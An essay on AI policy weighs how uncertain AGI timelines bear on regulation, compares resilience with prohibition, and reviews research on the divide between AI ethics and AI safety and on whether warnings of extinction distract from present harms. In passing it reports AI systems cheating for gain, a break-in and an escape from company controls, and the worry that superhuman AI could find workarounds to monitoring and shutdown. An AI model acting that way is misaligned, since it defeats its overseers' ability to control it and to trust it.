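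Slower progress would also delay AI's benefits. The Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* mentions economic growth and cures for diseases. Someone who dies in 2031 of an illness that AI would have cured in 2030 has lost as much as someone killed in an AI accident, though nobody will be able to identify that person.

Even people who dislike the present situation may prefer to wait before imposing rules. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, from the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, accepts that the public now relies mostly on faith in the laboratories. It still opposes mandatory safety standards for now, because of doubts that policymakers could design them.

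#### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a problem that affects both sides. While a technology is new, society can change it easily but doesn't know what effects it will have. By the time the effects are clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. The encryption controls are an example of acting before the effects were clear. Action on companion chatbots may come late, since they spread widely before researchers knew much about their effects.

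The dilemma means that waiting has a downside, though it isn't a general argument for either early or late rules. The usual compromise is to restrict a technology only after there is evidence of harm. This works well when evidence appears without anyone having to disclose it, as it does when cars crash. With AI, companies hold much of the evidence and may have no duty to share it.

Reporting duties are one way to get evidence. They let regulators learn that a model is dangerous, so they can act, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. But a large gap remains for AI that companies use for their own research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) finds that current reporting laws either don't adequately cover this use or don't specify what to measure. METR could study Anthropic's research only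 because Anthropic let it in. Anyone who wants evidence first therefore has a reason to support reporting and audits now. Narayanan and Kapoor want that evidence, and their Knight First Amendment Institute essay makes reducing uncertainty a leading goal of policy.

Lawmakers can also write rules that they must review after a few years. A revision can both loosen and tighten rules, as the EU's 2026 amendment did when it delayed some duties and added a ban. A review is less useful if companies that have paid to comply lobby to keep a bad rule because it burdens their new rivals.

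Waiting can also lead to worse rules, because a government that is suddenly alarmed and has no suitable law will use whatever powers it has. The Institute for Progress warns that a public backlash against AI could produce badly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres. According to *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026), the US government used export controls in June 2026 to bar foreigners from two Anthropic models, which forced the company to disable both.

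### Which measures need AGI to be close

Seven kinds of measure depend on the date of AGI to very different degrees:

| Measure | What it assumes | Its case if AGI is far off |
|---|---|---|
| Companion-chatbot laws | Chatbots are harming some users now | Unchanged |
| Liability | Harms have identifiable victims and solvent culprits | Unchanged or stronger |
| Incident reporting | Serious incidents are happening or soon will | Nearly unchanged |
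| Audits | Auditors take years to train | Still good, less urgent |
| Compute thresholds | Large training runs produce the most dangerous models | Good for now, poor as a permanent rule |
| Limits on closed-loop AI research | Self-improvement is near and dangerous | Mostly lost for limits, less so for monitoring |
| A ban on superintelligence, with a pause | Nobody can control superintelligence, and it may come soon | Mostly lost for the pause, weaker for the ban |

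Since November 2025, New York has required companion chatbots to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users that they are not talking to a person. A similar California law took effect in January 2026, and the EU now requires new chatbots to disclose that they are AI. These laws could fail, for instance if lonely people ignore the reminders, but whether they work does not depend on when AGI arrives.

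Liability works best for harms of moderate size. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft US Senate bill would give AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions. The threat of a lawsuit should make a company careful about a $1 billion accident. But a company worth $500 billion that causes $5 trillion of damage can pay for at most a tenth of it, so the threat is too weak for the largest harms. After an extinction, nobody would be left to sue. A person who thinks such disasters are far off can therefore rely on liability more than someone who thinks they are close.

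What developers must report depends heavily on how incidents are defined. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act gives developers 72 hours to report, while California's S.B. 53 and the EU's code of practice set deadlines by severity. According to CSIS, the American bills define catastrophic risk by thresholds of 50 to 100 deaths and $1 billion in damage, whereas the EU also counts disrupted infrastructure and rights violations. Regulators need warnings like the Hugging Face break-in, but a duty that applied only above the American thresholds would not have covered it.

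Lawmakers disagree more about audits. California and New York both considered requiring outside audits but dropped the requirement from their final laws. Illinois recently approved a bill that includes it, S.B. 315. If AGI is decades away, there is time to train good auditors before the danger is greatest, but auditing the models already on sale would still be useful.

A compute threshold determines which developers must obey the other rules. S.B. 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk above 10^25. A fixed number goes out of date as methods improve. If developers need half as much computing each year to reach the same ability, then in a little over three years they could match today's 10^26 model with 10^25 calculations, and the Californian law would not cover the new model. The EU can also name smaller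 models individually, so its rules depend less on the fixed number.

The date matters most for closed-loop AI research, in which AI systems run the research cycle with little or no human involvement. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that rules triggered by a public release don't cover this research, because it happens before any release. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bipartisan bill, would track how capable AI is of doing research alone (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*). In *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* (2026), Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute wants countries to go further and press companies to limit self-improvement at once, until research has made it safe. He attributes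 the proposal to Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief.

Deciding where to set such a limit is hard. *Comprehension Audits* cites a 2026 survey by Field, Douglas and Krueger in which 14 of 25 AI researchers ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. Some doubted that anyone could define a useful red line for it. One said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the real worry.

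Slow rulemaking is a bigger problem for people who expect AI to start improving itself soon. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, forecasts that a self-improvement loop will begin within 2 to 10 years. If every moment in that range is equally likely, a rule that takes 7.3 years has about a two-thirds chance of being late, while one that takes two years will be in time. People who share that forecast should probably prefer quick and crude monitoring to a careful law. People who think the loop is decades away would expect a limit to slow useful research for little gain, but monitoring would at least let them find out if they were wrong.

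Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their proposed ban on superintelligence on 3 September 2026. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", according to a summary from Sanders's office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

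The summary's definition of superintelligence includes any system that matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". This is closer to a definition of AGI, and it arguably covers products already on sale. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president said on the day of the announcement that the company's new model might qualify as AGI. Under this wording, the ban could be very costly even if real superintelligence is a century away. A ban with a narrower definition would cost little until someone was close to building superintelligence, so a person who doubts that this will happen soon could still accept it as insurance.

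### Resilience or prohibition

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, takes nearly the opposite view from Kapoor and Narayanan on how to respond to a danger whose timing is unknown.

In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments in September not to wait for another warning shot. He had argued in June that AI is becoming more capable much faster than researchers are learning to control it, and that even if one company found a solution, another could rush ahead without it. So he wants an international treaty that prohibits superintelligence, with export controls and sanctions against anyone who tries to build it.

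Miotti thinks countries could enforce the treaty today because the chip supply chain is narrow and data centres are visible in satellite images. One Taiwanese company makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, and one Dutch company makes the machines for producing them. But better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips could make monitoring impossible, perhaps within a few years. On this argument, the deadline for a treaty depends on the cost of computing, so a treaty could be urgent even if superintelligence is distant.

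A distant date also creates a problem for him. If superintelligence first becomes possible in 2070, the treaty has to work in 2070, long after his monitoring methods may have failed. It could still gain time, but countries would need a new way to enforce it before then.

Kapoor and Narayanan prefer making society more resilient to harm. They call an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts on anticipated harms, restricts people who are not directly responsible for them, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features it has, the stronger its justification must be. Controls on nuclear weapons had all the drawbacks of extraordinary intervention, but they were at least somewhat enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium. Kapoor and Narayanan see no such bottleneck for AI. Openly available models are only months behind the best ones, so restrictions would delay access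 to a capability by months at most.

They would rather spend money on defence. Hospitals, schools and power grids could use AI to find their own weaknesses, and governments could pay people who report software flaws. Companies that make DNA to order could screen their customers' requests more carefully. Computer security offers some precedent. For years, automated tools have been far better than people at finding certain flaws. Anyone could download these tools, and defenders came to rely on them heavily.

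This case for resilience does not depend on AI spreading slowly, because attackers, as Kapoor and Narayanan point out, don't have to wait for organisations to adopt it. They admit that the plan would be hard to carry out, because it needs new laws, funding and cooperation among many agencies, and the US federal government is bad at all of these. Restricting a few companies is much easier than carrying out such a plan.

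The two sides disagree less than they seem to about whether AI has a physical bottleneck, because they are mostly discussing different things. Building the world's most advanced model takes an enormous data centre, which satellites can find, but reproducing one of its abilities some months later takes much less hardware. A treaty might therefore delay the first superintelligence without doing much about criminals who use last year's models. Kapoor and Narayanan accept a version of this point when they say that good testing before release could give defenders more time.

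They disagree more deeply about superintelligence itself. Better software updates would not contain a machine that could defeat an army, and it isn't obvious that anything else in the resilience programme would. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the usual description of such a machine incoherent. The AI Futures Project answers that if AI could improve itself, their judgements about what it can't do would be irrelevant. It has also proposed a middle course, in which governments spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026).

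For someone who thinks superintelligence is possible but distant, resilience is the better use of money now, because it reduces harms that are already possible. Keeping prohibition available would still be sensible. Brakel suggests investing in hardware that could verify a future agreement between the United States and China. This hardware will take time to develop, and a treaty will be worth little if countries start work on the hardware only after deciding they want a treaty.

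### When the forecast behind a law fails

Suppose a politician wins support for a law by warning that AGI will arrive by 2030, but privately thinks the chance is 30%. By that estimate, the warning has a 70% chance of being wrong, and opponents will then quote it in 2031. The danger might be no smaller by then, because on Ben's forecast a few years without AGI barely change the chance that it arrives in the following year. But voters who expected AGI by 2030 may reasonably feel misled, and they may stop listening to the same people about chatbots or computer security.

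There is little direct evidence of how often this happens, but political interest in AI safety did fall after 2023. According to CSIS, an international summit on AI safety was followed by an "Action" summit and then an "Impact" summit, and the British and American safety institutes both dropped "safety" from their names. Interest returned in April 2026, when Anthropic held back its Mythos model because of its hacking ability. A change of president explains much of the American decline, so failed forecasts may have had little to do with it. Still, a law that takes seven years to come fully into force will probably have to survive a period when few politicians are worried.

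Lawmakers can protect a rule by defending it only with the claims it depends on. If they put a companion-chatbot law and a pause on advanced AI in separate bills, a wrong prediction of when AGI will arrive can discredit only the pause. It is also more honest to give a 10% chance of AGI by 2035 than to promise an arrival date, though voters have no good way to check such an estimate.

Duties could also depend on what AI can do instead of on the year. A rule might require human approval of every training run once independent testers find that a model can do most of a laboratory's research. The rule would impose no burden if progress stalled, and it would apply sooner if progress was faster than expected. Agreeing on the test in advance would be difficult, and some researchers in the Field survey doubted that anyone could do it for self-improvement.

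Predictions of nearer harms can also fail. A law that politicians promoted in 2023 as protection against widespread election deepfakes would have been hard to justify three years later, even if its supporters had never mentioned AGI. Reporting laws are less exposed to this problem, because the public also wants to know when a year has few incidents.

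## How people join present harms to long-run dangers, and whether the two compete

Many researchers think present harms and long-run dangers are connected, even though lawmakers can address them in separate bills, such as a chatbot law and a pause on advanced AI. Others think the two compete, because warnings about a distant catastrophe take attention and money away from people AI is already harming. Part of this dispute arises because people use "near-term" and "long-term" in several senses at once.

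### Four meanings of "near-term" and "long-term"

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, examined how researchers who study AI's effects on society use the two terms. They found that the terms run together four separate questions:

- **Capabilities:** Does the concern involve current AI systems or much more advanced ones?
- **Impacts:** Would the effects on society come immediately or far in the future?
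- **Certainty:** Do researchers understand the problem well, or is it speculative?
- **Extremity:** How large would the harm be?

All four are matters of degree. Capabilities and impacts are about time, while certainty and extremity are often a researcher's reasons for choosing a subject. The computer scientist Andrew Ng, for example, did not worry about advanced AI for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. Nobody had been there yet, so he couldn't see how to work on the problem productively.

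Suppose that many employers use software that unfairly rejects women. Most people would call this a near-term concern, and it does involve existing systems. But its impacts could be both immediate and distant, since a woman may lose a job this week and decades of such decisions could entrench inequality for generations. The bias itself is fairly easy to study, while the effect on later generations is speculative. The harm is serious and widespread but nowhere near extinction. A superintelligence that seized control in 2029 would be a "long-term" concern by three of the four measures, even though its impacts would come within about three years:

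| | Biased hiring software | A superintelligence that seizes control in 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Existing systems | Much more advanced systems |
| Impacts | This week, and perhaps for generations | Within about three years |
| Certainty | Bias fairly well understood, lasting effects speculative | Speculative |
| Extremity | Serious and widespread | As large as a harm can be |

Researchers have argued past each other by confusing when superhuman AI will arrive with whether its risks deserve work now. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed Nick Bostrom's claim that such AI could threaten humanity's existence, citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument had never assumed it would come soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about whether the problem was important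 and tractable enough to work on at the time.

The two labels also leave out some subjects entirely. Prunkl and Whittlestone mostly study the lasting effects of fairly ordinary AI, a subject they chose because researchers on both sides had neglected it.

### Ways of joining the claims

People use at least five arguments to connect present harms to long-run dangers. These arguments have different weak points, so it matters which one a person is making.

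#### Present failures are early cases of later ones

On this view, whatever makes AI systems misbehave in small ways today will still be present in stronger systems, which will therefore misbehave in the same way with worse results. The Hugging Face break-in fits this pattern, since a more capable system with the same tendency to cheat could do something similar for a larger gain.

The argument assumes that the causes of present failures will persist in later systems, which is doubtful. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) notes that researchers disagree about whether present failures are small-scale previews of later alignment problems. The answer probably depends on the failure. A better chatbot may stop inventing court cases. But if a model cheats because its training rewarded high scores, more skill could make it better at cheating. Marcus's complaint that current machines are unreliable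 therefore gives little support to a warning about superintelligence, and the break-in gives rather more. Even so, future systems may work so differently that their failures have other causes.

#### Present harms leave society less able to cope

Present harms might also make a later catastrophe more likely without resembling it. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that AI's effects on society and politics, besides doing harm now, can magnify other existential risks. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) give an example in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch: human rights violations erode democracy, weaker democracies fail to coordinate, and without coordination the world can't deal with an existential threat. They consider this route to collapse about as plausible as misaligned AI.

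Every link in such a chain has to hold, so if each of these three had a 30% chance, the whole chain would have a chance of less than 3%. The argument is closely related to the idea of accumulative existential risk, and nobody has measured the links in either case. Someone could reasonably answer that nobody has measured the chance of misalignment either.

#### Both have the same cause

A company that releases a companion chatbot too early because of competition might release a much more dangerous system too early for the same reason. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, find that people worried about present harms and people worried about extinction both blame competitive pressure and limited accountability. If both groups are right, removing these causes should help with present harms and the risk of extinction.

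But one remedy may not fix both present harms and long-run dangers, even if they share a cause. If the cause is that a few companies have too much power, an obvious remedy is to help more companies compete with them, which would give workers and customers more choice. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, however, adding teams usually makes a disaster more likely. A shared remedy is more plausible if the cause is poor oversight, because an inspector with access to a company can look for both discrimination and dangerous capabilities, though the two jobs need different skills.

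#### The same measures serve both

A person can think extinction very unlikely and still accept that work on present harms reduces the risk. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* calls extinction by a rogue AI "an extremely unlikely scenario", but adds that researchers can reduce the risk by working on tangible present problems. This approach doesn't require anyone to make existential risk a global priority.

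A measure that helps with two problems may not be the best one for either, though, and some safeguards conflict. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) collects examples from other researchers. Methods that make language models produce less toxic speech have also biased them against marginalised groups. Training a system that both resists attack and protects private data is provably harder than achieving either aim alone. Publishing a model so that anyone can run it makes people less dependent on a few companies, but it also lets criminals remove the safeguards. Somebody has to decide which harm matters more in such cases, because the claim that the same measures serve both doesn't settle it.

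#### People agree on a measure for different reasons

Stix and Maas propose a more modest approach, which requires no factual link between present and future harms. They borrow from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement," in which people who disagree about principles adopt a measure together without settling why it is right. They recommend this when the disagreement looks unlikely to end soon and a shared practical problem is urgent. Their precedents include the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

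They suggest four areas where such agreements could work. One is caution about publishing AI research that others could misuse. People concerned about the present may fear that criminals will exploit the research or use it to spread misinformation, while those concerned about the long run may fear the open development of very advanced AI. Another is limits on technology that lets companies or governments secretly shape what people think. Many people already object to this as manipulation, and it also matters to anyone who fears that one generation could use AI to impose its values on all later ones. The other two are military AI, where campaigners from both sides have worked together for years, and protecting public debate from disinformation.

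Stix and Maas acknowledge the drawbacks. An agreement may break down suddenly when AI changes, because nobody worked out what it depended on. It may cut short a debate that would have led both sides to a better measure. Or it may be as vague as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", which requires nothing specific of developers.

They also think experts have more influence when they are united. Biologists met at Asilomar in 1975 to set shared standards for recombinant DNA research, and scientists who opposed missile defences helped bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in the early 2000s and arguably lost influence as a result. These three selected cases make the idea plausible, but they can't show how often unity works.

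### What rivals agreed on in November 2025

The policy half of Asterisk's Common Ground essay is a good test of this approach, because its authors disagree deeply about how AI will develop. The essay grew out of a July 2025 workshop where some of them spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, found none. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, then wrote a first draft, which Narayanan, Kapoor and the three *AI 2027* authors revised until it represented all their views.

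They agreed on six points about policy. The essay does not always give each side's reasons separately, so some of the reasons in the table are inferences from their wider views.

| What they agree on | Why Narayanan and Kapoor would accept it | Why Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen would accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment is unsolved, and nobody should rely on it as the only defence | Other kinds of control can help to manage the risks | Other controls help with weaker AI, but alignment will be essential for strong AGI |
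| AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons or data centres | AI is unreliable, and deciding how to use it should remain a human job | A misaligned system could use that power to cause a catastrophe |
| Developers should be open about safety, with independent audits and protection for whistleblowers | Better evidence leads to better policy | Outsiders need to know how close companies are to automating AI research |
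| Governments need enough expertise to follow the industry | Many defences depend on organisations outside it | They may have to react quickly to a dangerous advance |
| The spread of AI through the economy is generally good | Society benefits only when people use the technology | People learn about AI's strengths and risks while it is still fairly weak |
| A secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous | Secrecy prevents oversight, even if progress soon meets a bottleneck | Superintelligence could arrive before anyone outside the company could intervene |

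Some of these points are specific enough to guide a law. For example, the authors want auditors to evaluate systems during and at the end of training, and legal protection for independent safety researchers. Their support for the spread of AI is much vaguer, and they add that they don't recommend "ramming AI into everything as fast as possible".

Other points of apparent agreement hide different views about the future. The three *AI 2027* authors add in a footnote that it may one day make sense to hand important decisions to AI, once someone has rigorously shown that the systems are aligned or adequately controlled. Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to remain a large part of what people do.

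#### Where the agreement stops

The most important disagreement is about whether controls other than alignment would work on strong AGI. These include limiting what a system can reach, monitoring it, requiring human approval for risky actions and keeping the ability to shut it down. They are useful because they don't depend on the system having good aims. All the authors want them for present AI, and all say people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned.

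Narayanan and Kapoor expect these controls to keep helping as AI improves, but Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expect them to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. This is probably because people design controls to block the workarounds they can think of, and a system more capable than any person may think of others.

Each side can cite the incidents of 2026 as evidence. OpenAI's staff took several days to learn of the Hugging Face break-in, but the company's monitoring system detected September's smaller escape within 15 minutes. OpenAI seems to have improved its controls between the two incidents. But neither incident involved anything close to strong AGI, and nobody can fully test a control against strong AGI before it exists.

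This disagreement would matter a lot if an audit found that a company was about to automate AI research completely. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the company could probably continue under close supervision, whereas if *AI 2027* is right, supervision would gain some time at most, and the company should not build strong AGI until somebody has solved alignment. Both sides would have supported the audit but would disagree about how to respond to it. Stix and Maas warned that agreement could break down suddenly in this way.

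The period of agreement may also end sooner than expected. The essay is about the next few years, and Lifland and colleagues have since forecast much earlier dates for very capable AI. They therefore have reason to think that the period may be nearly over, while Narayanan and Kapoor have no comparable reason.

### How far apart AI ethics and AI safety are

Both sides of the Common Ground essay mostly discuss advanced AI, so we can learn little from their agreement about the wider divide between the fields of AI ethics and AI safety. AI ethics mainly studies harms from systems already in use, such as discrimination and a lack of accountability. AI safety mainly studies how to make AI systems, including more capable future ones, behave as intended.

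Bristow and colleagues find real differences between AI safety and AI ethics, though they call the usual picture of two hostile camps a caricature. People in AI safety think developers will eventually be able to build systems that nobody can control, while people in AI ethics mostly consider the chance of this negligible or zero in the foreseeable future. The two groups also tend to have different values. Safety researchers often want to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics researchers often give priority to whoever is worst off now.

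Ethics researchers often complain that safety research distracts from real harms. Safety researchers, and engineers more generally, often complain that calls for justice or inclusion are hard to turn into changes to a model. Two recent studies tried to measure how separate the two fields have become.

#### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied co-authorship in the two fields. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They filtered these with 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then checked the results with a language model, which left 6,442 papers. They classed 2,874 as purely about safety, 2,959 as purely about ethics and 609 as mixed. They then drew a network of the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of these papers, linking any two who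 had written one together.

In this network, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same category, significantly more than in networks with shuffled labels or links. Chains of at most five co-authorships connected 16.9% of the pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller assigned the labels at random.

They also emphasise that a few people connect the two fields. The best-connected 1% of authors were on 58.0% of the shortest routes between safety and ethics researchers. But the figure was still 52.9% when the labels were randomised, so most of this concentration is unrelated to the divide. In networks like this, a few very prolific people connect almost everyone. Removing the 100 best-connected authors completely broke the routes through the top 1%, but it also did so in the randomised networks.

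The fields look less isolated than the 83.1% figure suggests when the authors are classified by keyword, since 51% of those in the network counted as mixed because their papers contained keywords from both fields. A single stray keyword could qualify an author, so this doesn't prove that half of them work seriously on both subjects. The network also records only coauthorship, so it misses researchers who read or use work from the other field without writing papers with people in it.

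#### What the papers say about the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at the content of papers instead. They collected 1,775 ethics papers from that field's two main conferences. Safety has no conference of its own, so they drew 1,780 safety papers from an existing collection of peer-reviewed work and from papers and preprints by 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, then scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it engaged with the other field and, separately, on how far it brought the two fields' ideas together. They counted scores of 3 or 4 as high.

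| Type of paper | Engages with the other field | Brings the fields together | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 95.4% of the total |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

(These figures leave out 19 papers whose full text was not online.)

Open hostility between AI ethics and AI safety is rare in published research, appearing in about one paper in 110. It was more common in ethics papers (1.48%) than in safety papers (0.34%). Safety papers were more likely to mention the other field, though usually only in passing.

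Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but their scores measure only whether a paper discusses them. Someone writing about how a vision system copes with blurred photographs may have no reason to mention AI ethics. Most specialised papers in any subject ignore most neighbouring subjects, so it is hard to know whether the 95.4% figure is unusual without a comparison between two fields that are not in dispute.

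The scoring was also somewhat subjective. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves, and at first their scores agreed only moderately with the model's: 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for bringing the fields together, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their own scores, so the higher figures are not an independent check.

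Their more useful finding is that the fields work on several of the same problems. Both study how to explain what an AI system is doing, whether tests measure what they claim to measure, and how to govern the technology. They overlap most directly on the question of whose values an AI system should follow. Of the 59 papers that engage with the other field, about three quarters from each side discuss what evidence a claim about safety needs. None of the 59 deal with technical work on resisting attacks, though about a fifth of the papers that don't engage with the other field do.

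Neither study measured money or political influence. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say funding and lobbying may be the main causes of the hostility that exists, and the most serious accusation against long-run warnings is also about money and political influence.

### Whether long-run warnings crowd out present harms

The accusation became prominent in 2023, when many ethics researchers criticised the open letter Marcus had signed calling for a pause. It returned in September 2026, after several heads of AI companies joined calls for a slowdown. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) called talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms".

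A common reply is that people can care about both present harms and long-run dangers. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) gave this reply to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday. The reply seems right about what people should do, but the critics mostly claim that the two concerns compete in practice, and they describe several ways this could happen.

#### Large numbers and powerful arguments

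AlgorithmWatch accepts that long-term risks are real but objects to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate present decisions. Suppose a project has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction, and 10 trillion people would otherwise live in the future. On average, the project saves 10 million lives, so a longtermist would rank it above one that is certain to save a million people today. Loi and colleagues argue that someone who calculates this way will always put present harms second. They add that the calculation has no place for human rights, which are not supposed to be outweighed by benefits elsewhere.

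This is a strong objection to longtermism but a weaker one to worrying about extinction. If Hubinger is right that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade, the expected death toll is about 800 million people alive today, which is alarming even without counting future generations. The dispute would then be over whether 10% is a sensible estimate. Loi and colleagues doubt that too, because such figures are personal judgements about something that has never happened.

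In 2025 the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, called AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because the promise of AGI can be used to justify almost any harm. It gives the example of Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, who dismissed concern about data centres' energy use by saying that powerful AI has the best chance of solving climate change. The institute thinks warnings of extinction have a similar effect, in that they make AI seem all-powerful, encourage a race with China and reduce the policy debate to a choice between speeding up and slowing down.

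Bessent's remark that "nothing else matters" if China pulls ahead is a good example of an argument that cuts off debate about other concerns. But Bessent was talking about losing a race and Schmidt about benefits, and neither was warning of extinction. The institute's case is therefore stronger against promises of AGI than against warnings about it, although the same companies often make both.

#### Money and power for the laboratories

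Marcus goes further and thinks the warnings have helped the companies they were meant to restrain. In his September 2026 essay, he wrote that whenever people shout that AI will kill everyone, venture capitalists "toss in billions more". He thinks this has concentrated power in a few companies, which is very dangerous in itself. Earlier, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he blamed such warnings for convincing the White House that language models were vital to the nation's survival. Meanwhile, he wrote, cybercrime, misinformation and deepfake pornography got too little attention. He also worries that nobody will listen when real AGI is close.

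Some investors plausibly hear "this could destroy the world" as "this is extremely powerful". But *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) offers a simpler explanation for why investment and warnings increased together. ChatGPT made people want to invest in AI, and the rapid development that followed made others worry about it. If so, the investment would have come even without the warnings.

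The events of September 2026 don't fit Marcus's account very well either. Lennard, who shares much of his suspicion, noted that AI stocks fell in the days when the warnings were most prominent. A few days of share prices are a poor guide to long-term investment, and other news may have caused the fall. A better test would be whether private investment rises after a prominent warning that doesn't coincide with an impressive new product.

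#### What experiments show about public concern

The best direct evidence is about ordinary people's attitudes. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) registered their predictions in advance and ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total.

| Experiment | Date | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | February 2024 | 3,000 in the United States |
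| 2 | May 2024 | 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom |
| 3 | June 2024 | 4,800 in the United States |

Each participant saw either no headlines or five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

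In the first experiment, headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and their ratings for immediate harm by 0.18 points. If long-run warnings distract people from immediate harms, the ratings for immediate harm should have fallen. In the third experiment, the rise for immediate harm was smaller and no longer statistically significant once Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests.

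One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed significance after the same adjustment (p = 0.051). The larger third experiment found no such drop, and its estimate was slightly positive, at 0.11. The paper's title therefore slightly overstates the results, though they show no consistent sign of distraction. People in every group also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

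The experiments measured reactions to five headlines immediately after people read them, and years of coverage could have a different effect. In September 2026, Hubinger's message alone had 37 million views within about two days, on top of television interviews and newspaper articles. Participants could also give every risk a high rating, since they did not have to choose between them.

#### What they cannot show about funding, lobbying and law

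Foundations, newspapers and legislatures do have to choose between present harms and long-run dangers. A foundation that spends $10 million on alignment can't spend the same money on studying discrimination, even if its staff care about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, takes the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but considers the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention an open question.

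Loi and colleagues point out that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research. This reduced funding for work on present harms only to the extent that donors would otherwise have funded that work. If 10% of the money would have gone there, the loss is about $34 million, and if all of it would have gone to global health or other causes, there is no loss. Nobody has published a good estimate of this share. Bristow and colleagues also report that some people in AI safety deny that their field has more resources than work on present harms.

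The evidence on lobbying is suggestive but not conclusive. Open Philanthropy's fellowship programme placed a staff member in Senator Martin Heinrich's office in 2022, and Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. Loi and colleagues cite this as a channel of influence, and it probably was one. To show that it harmed anyone, they would need an example of a proposal about present harms that the senators dropped or delayed because of it. Companies could also use warnings about long-run dangers to resist rules that would cost them money now. Swoboda and colleagues accept that executives who oppose regulation and recommend self-regulation could distract from present harms, but they question whether those executives' influence comes from talk of existential risk.

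California adopted rules for companion chatbots and for the most advanced models at about the same time, so at least one legislature was able to deal with both. Lennard also describes growing opposition to data centres and bans on AI in classrooms in the same weeks as the warnings. She suspects that executives wanted to change the subject, but if they did, it is not clear that they succeeded.

Attention also sometimes does little for either cause. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon had not explained what anyone should do about his warning. A warning without a proposal may displace other news for a week without changing any budget or bill. Researchers could study this by comparing grants, hearings and bills before and after the largest waves of warnings, in May 2023 and September 2026. They would need to separate the effect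 of the warnings from that of new AI models released around the same time.
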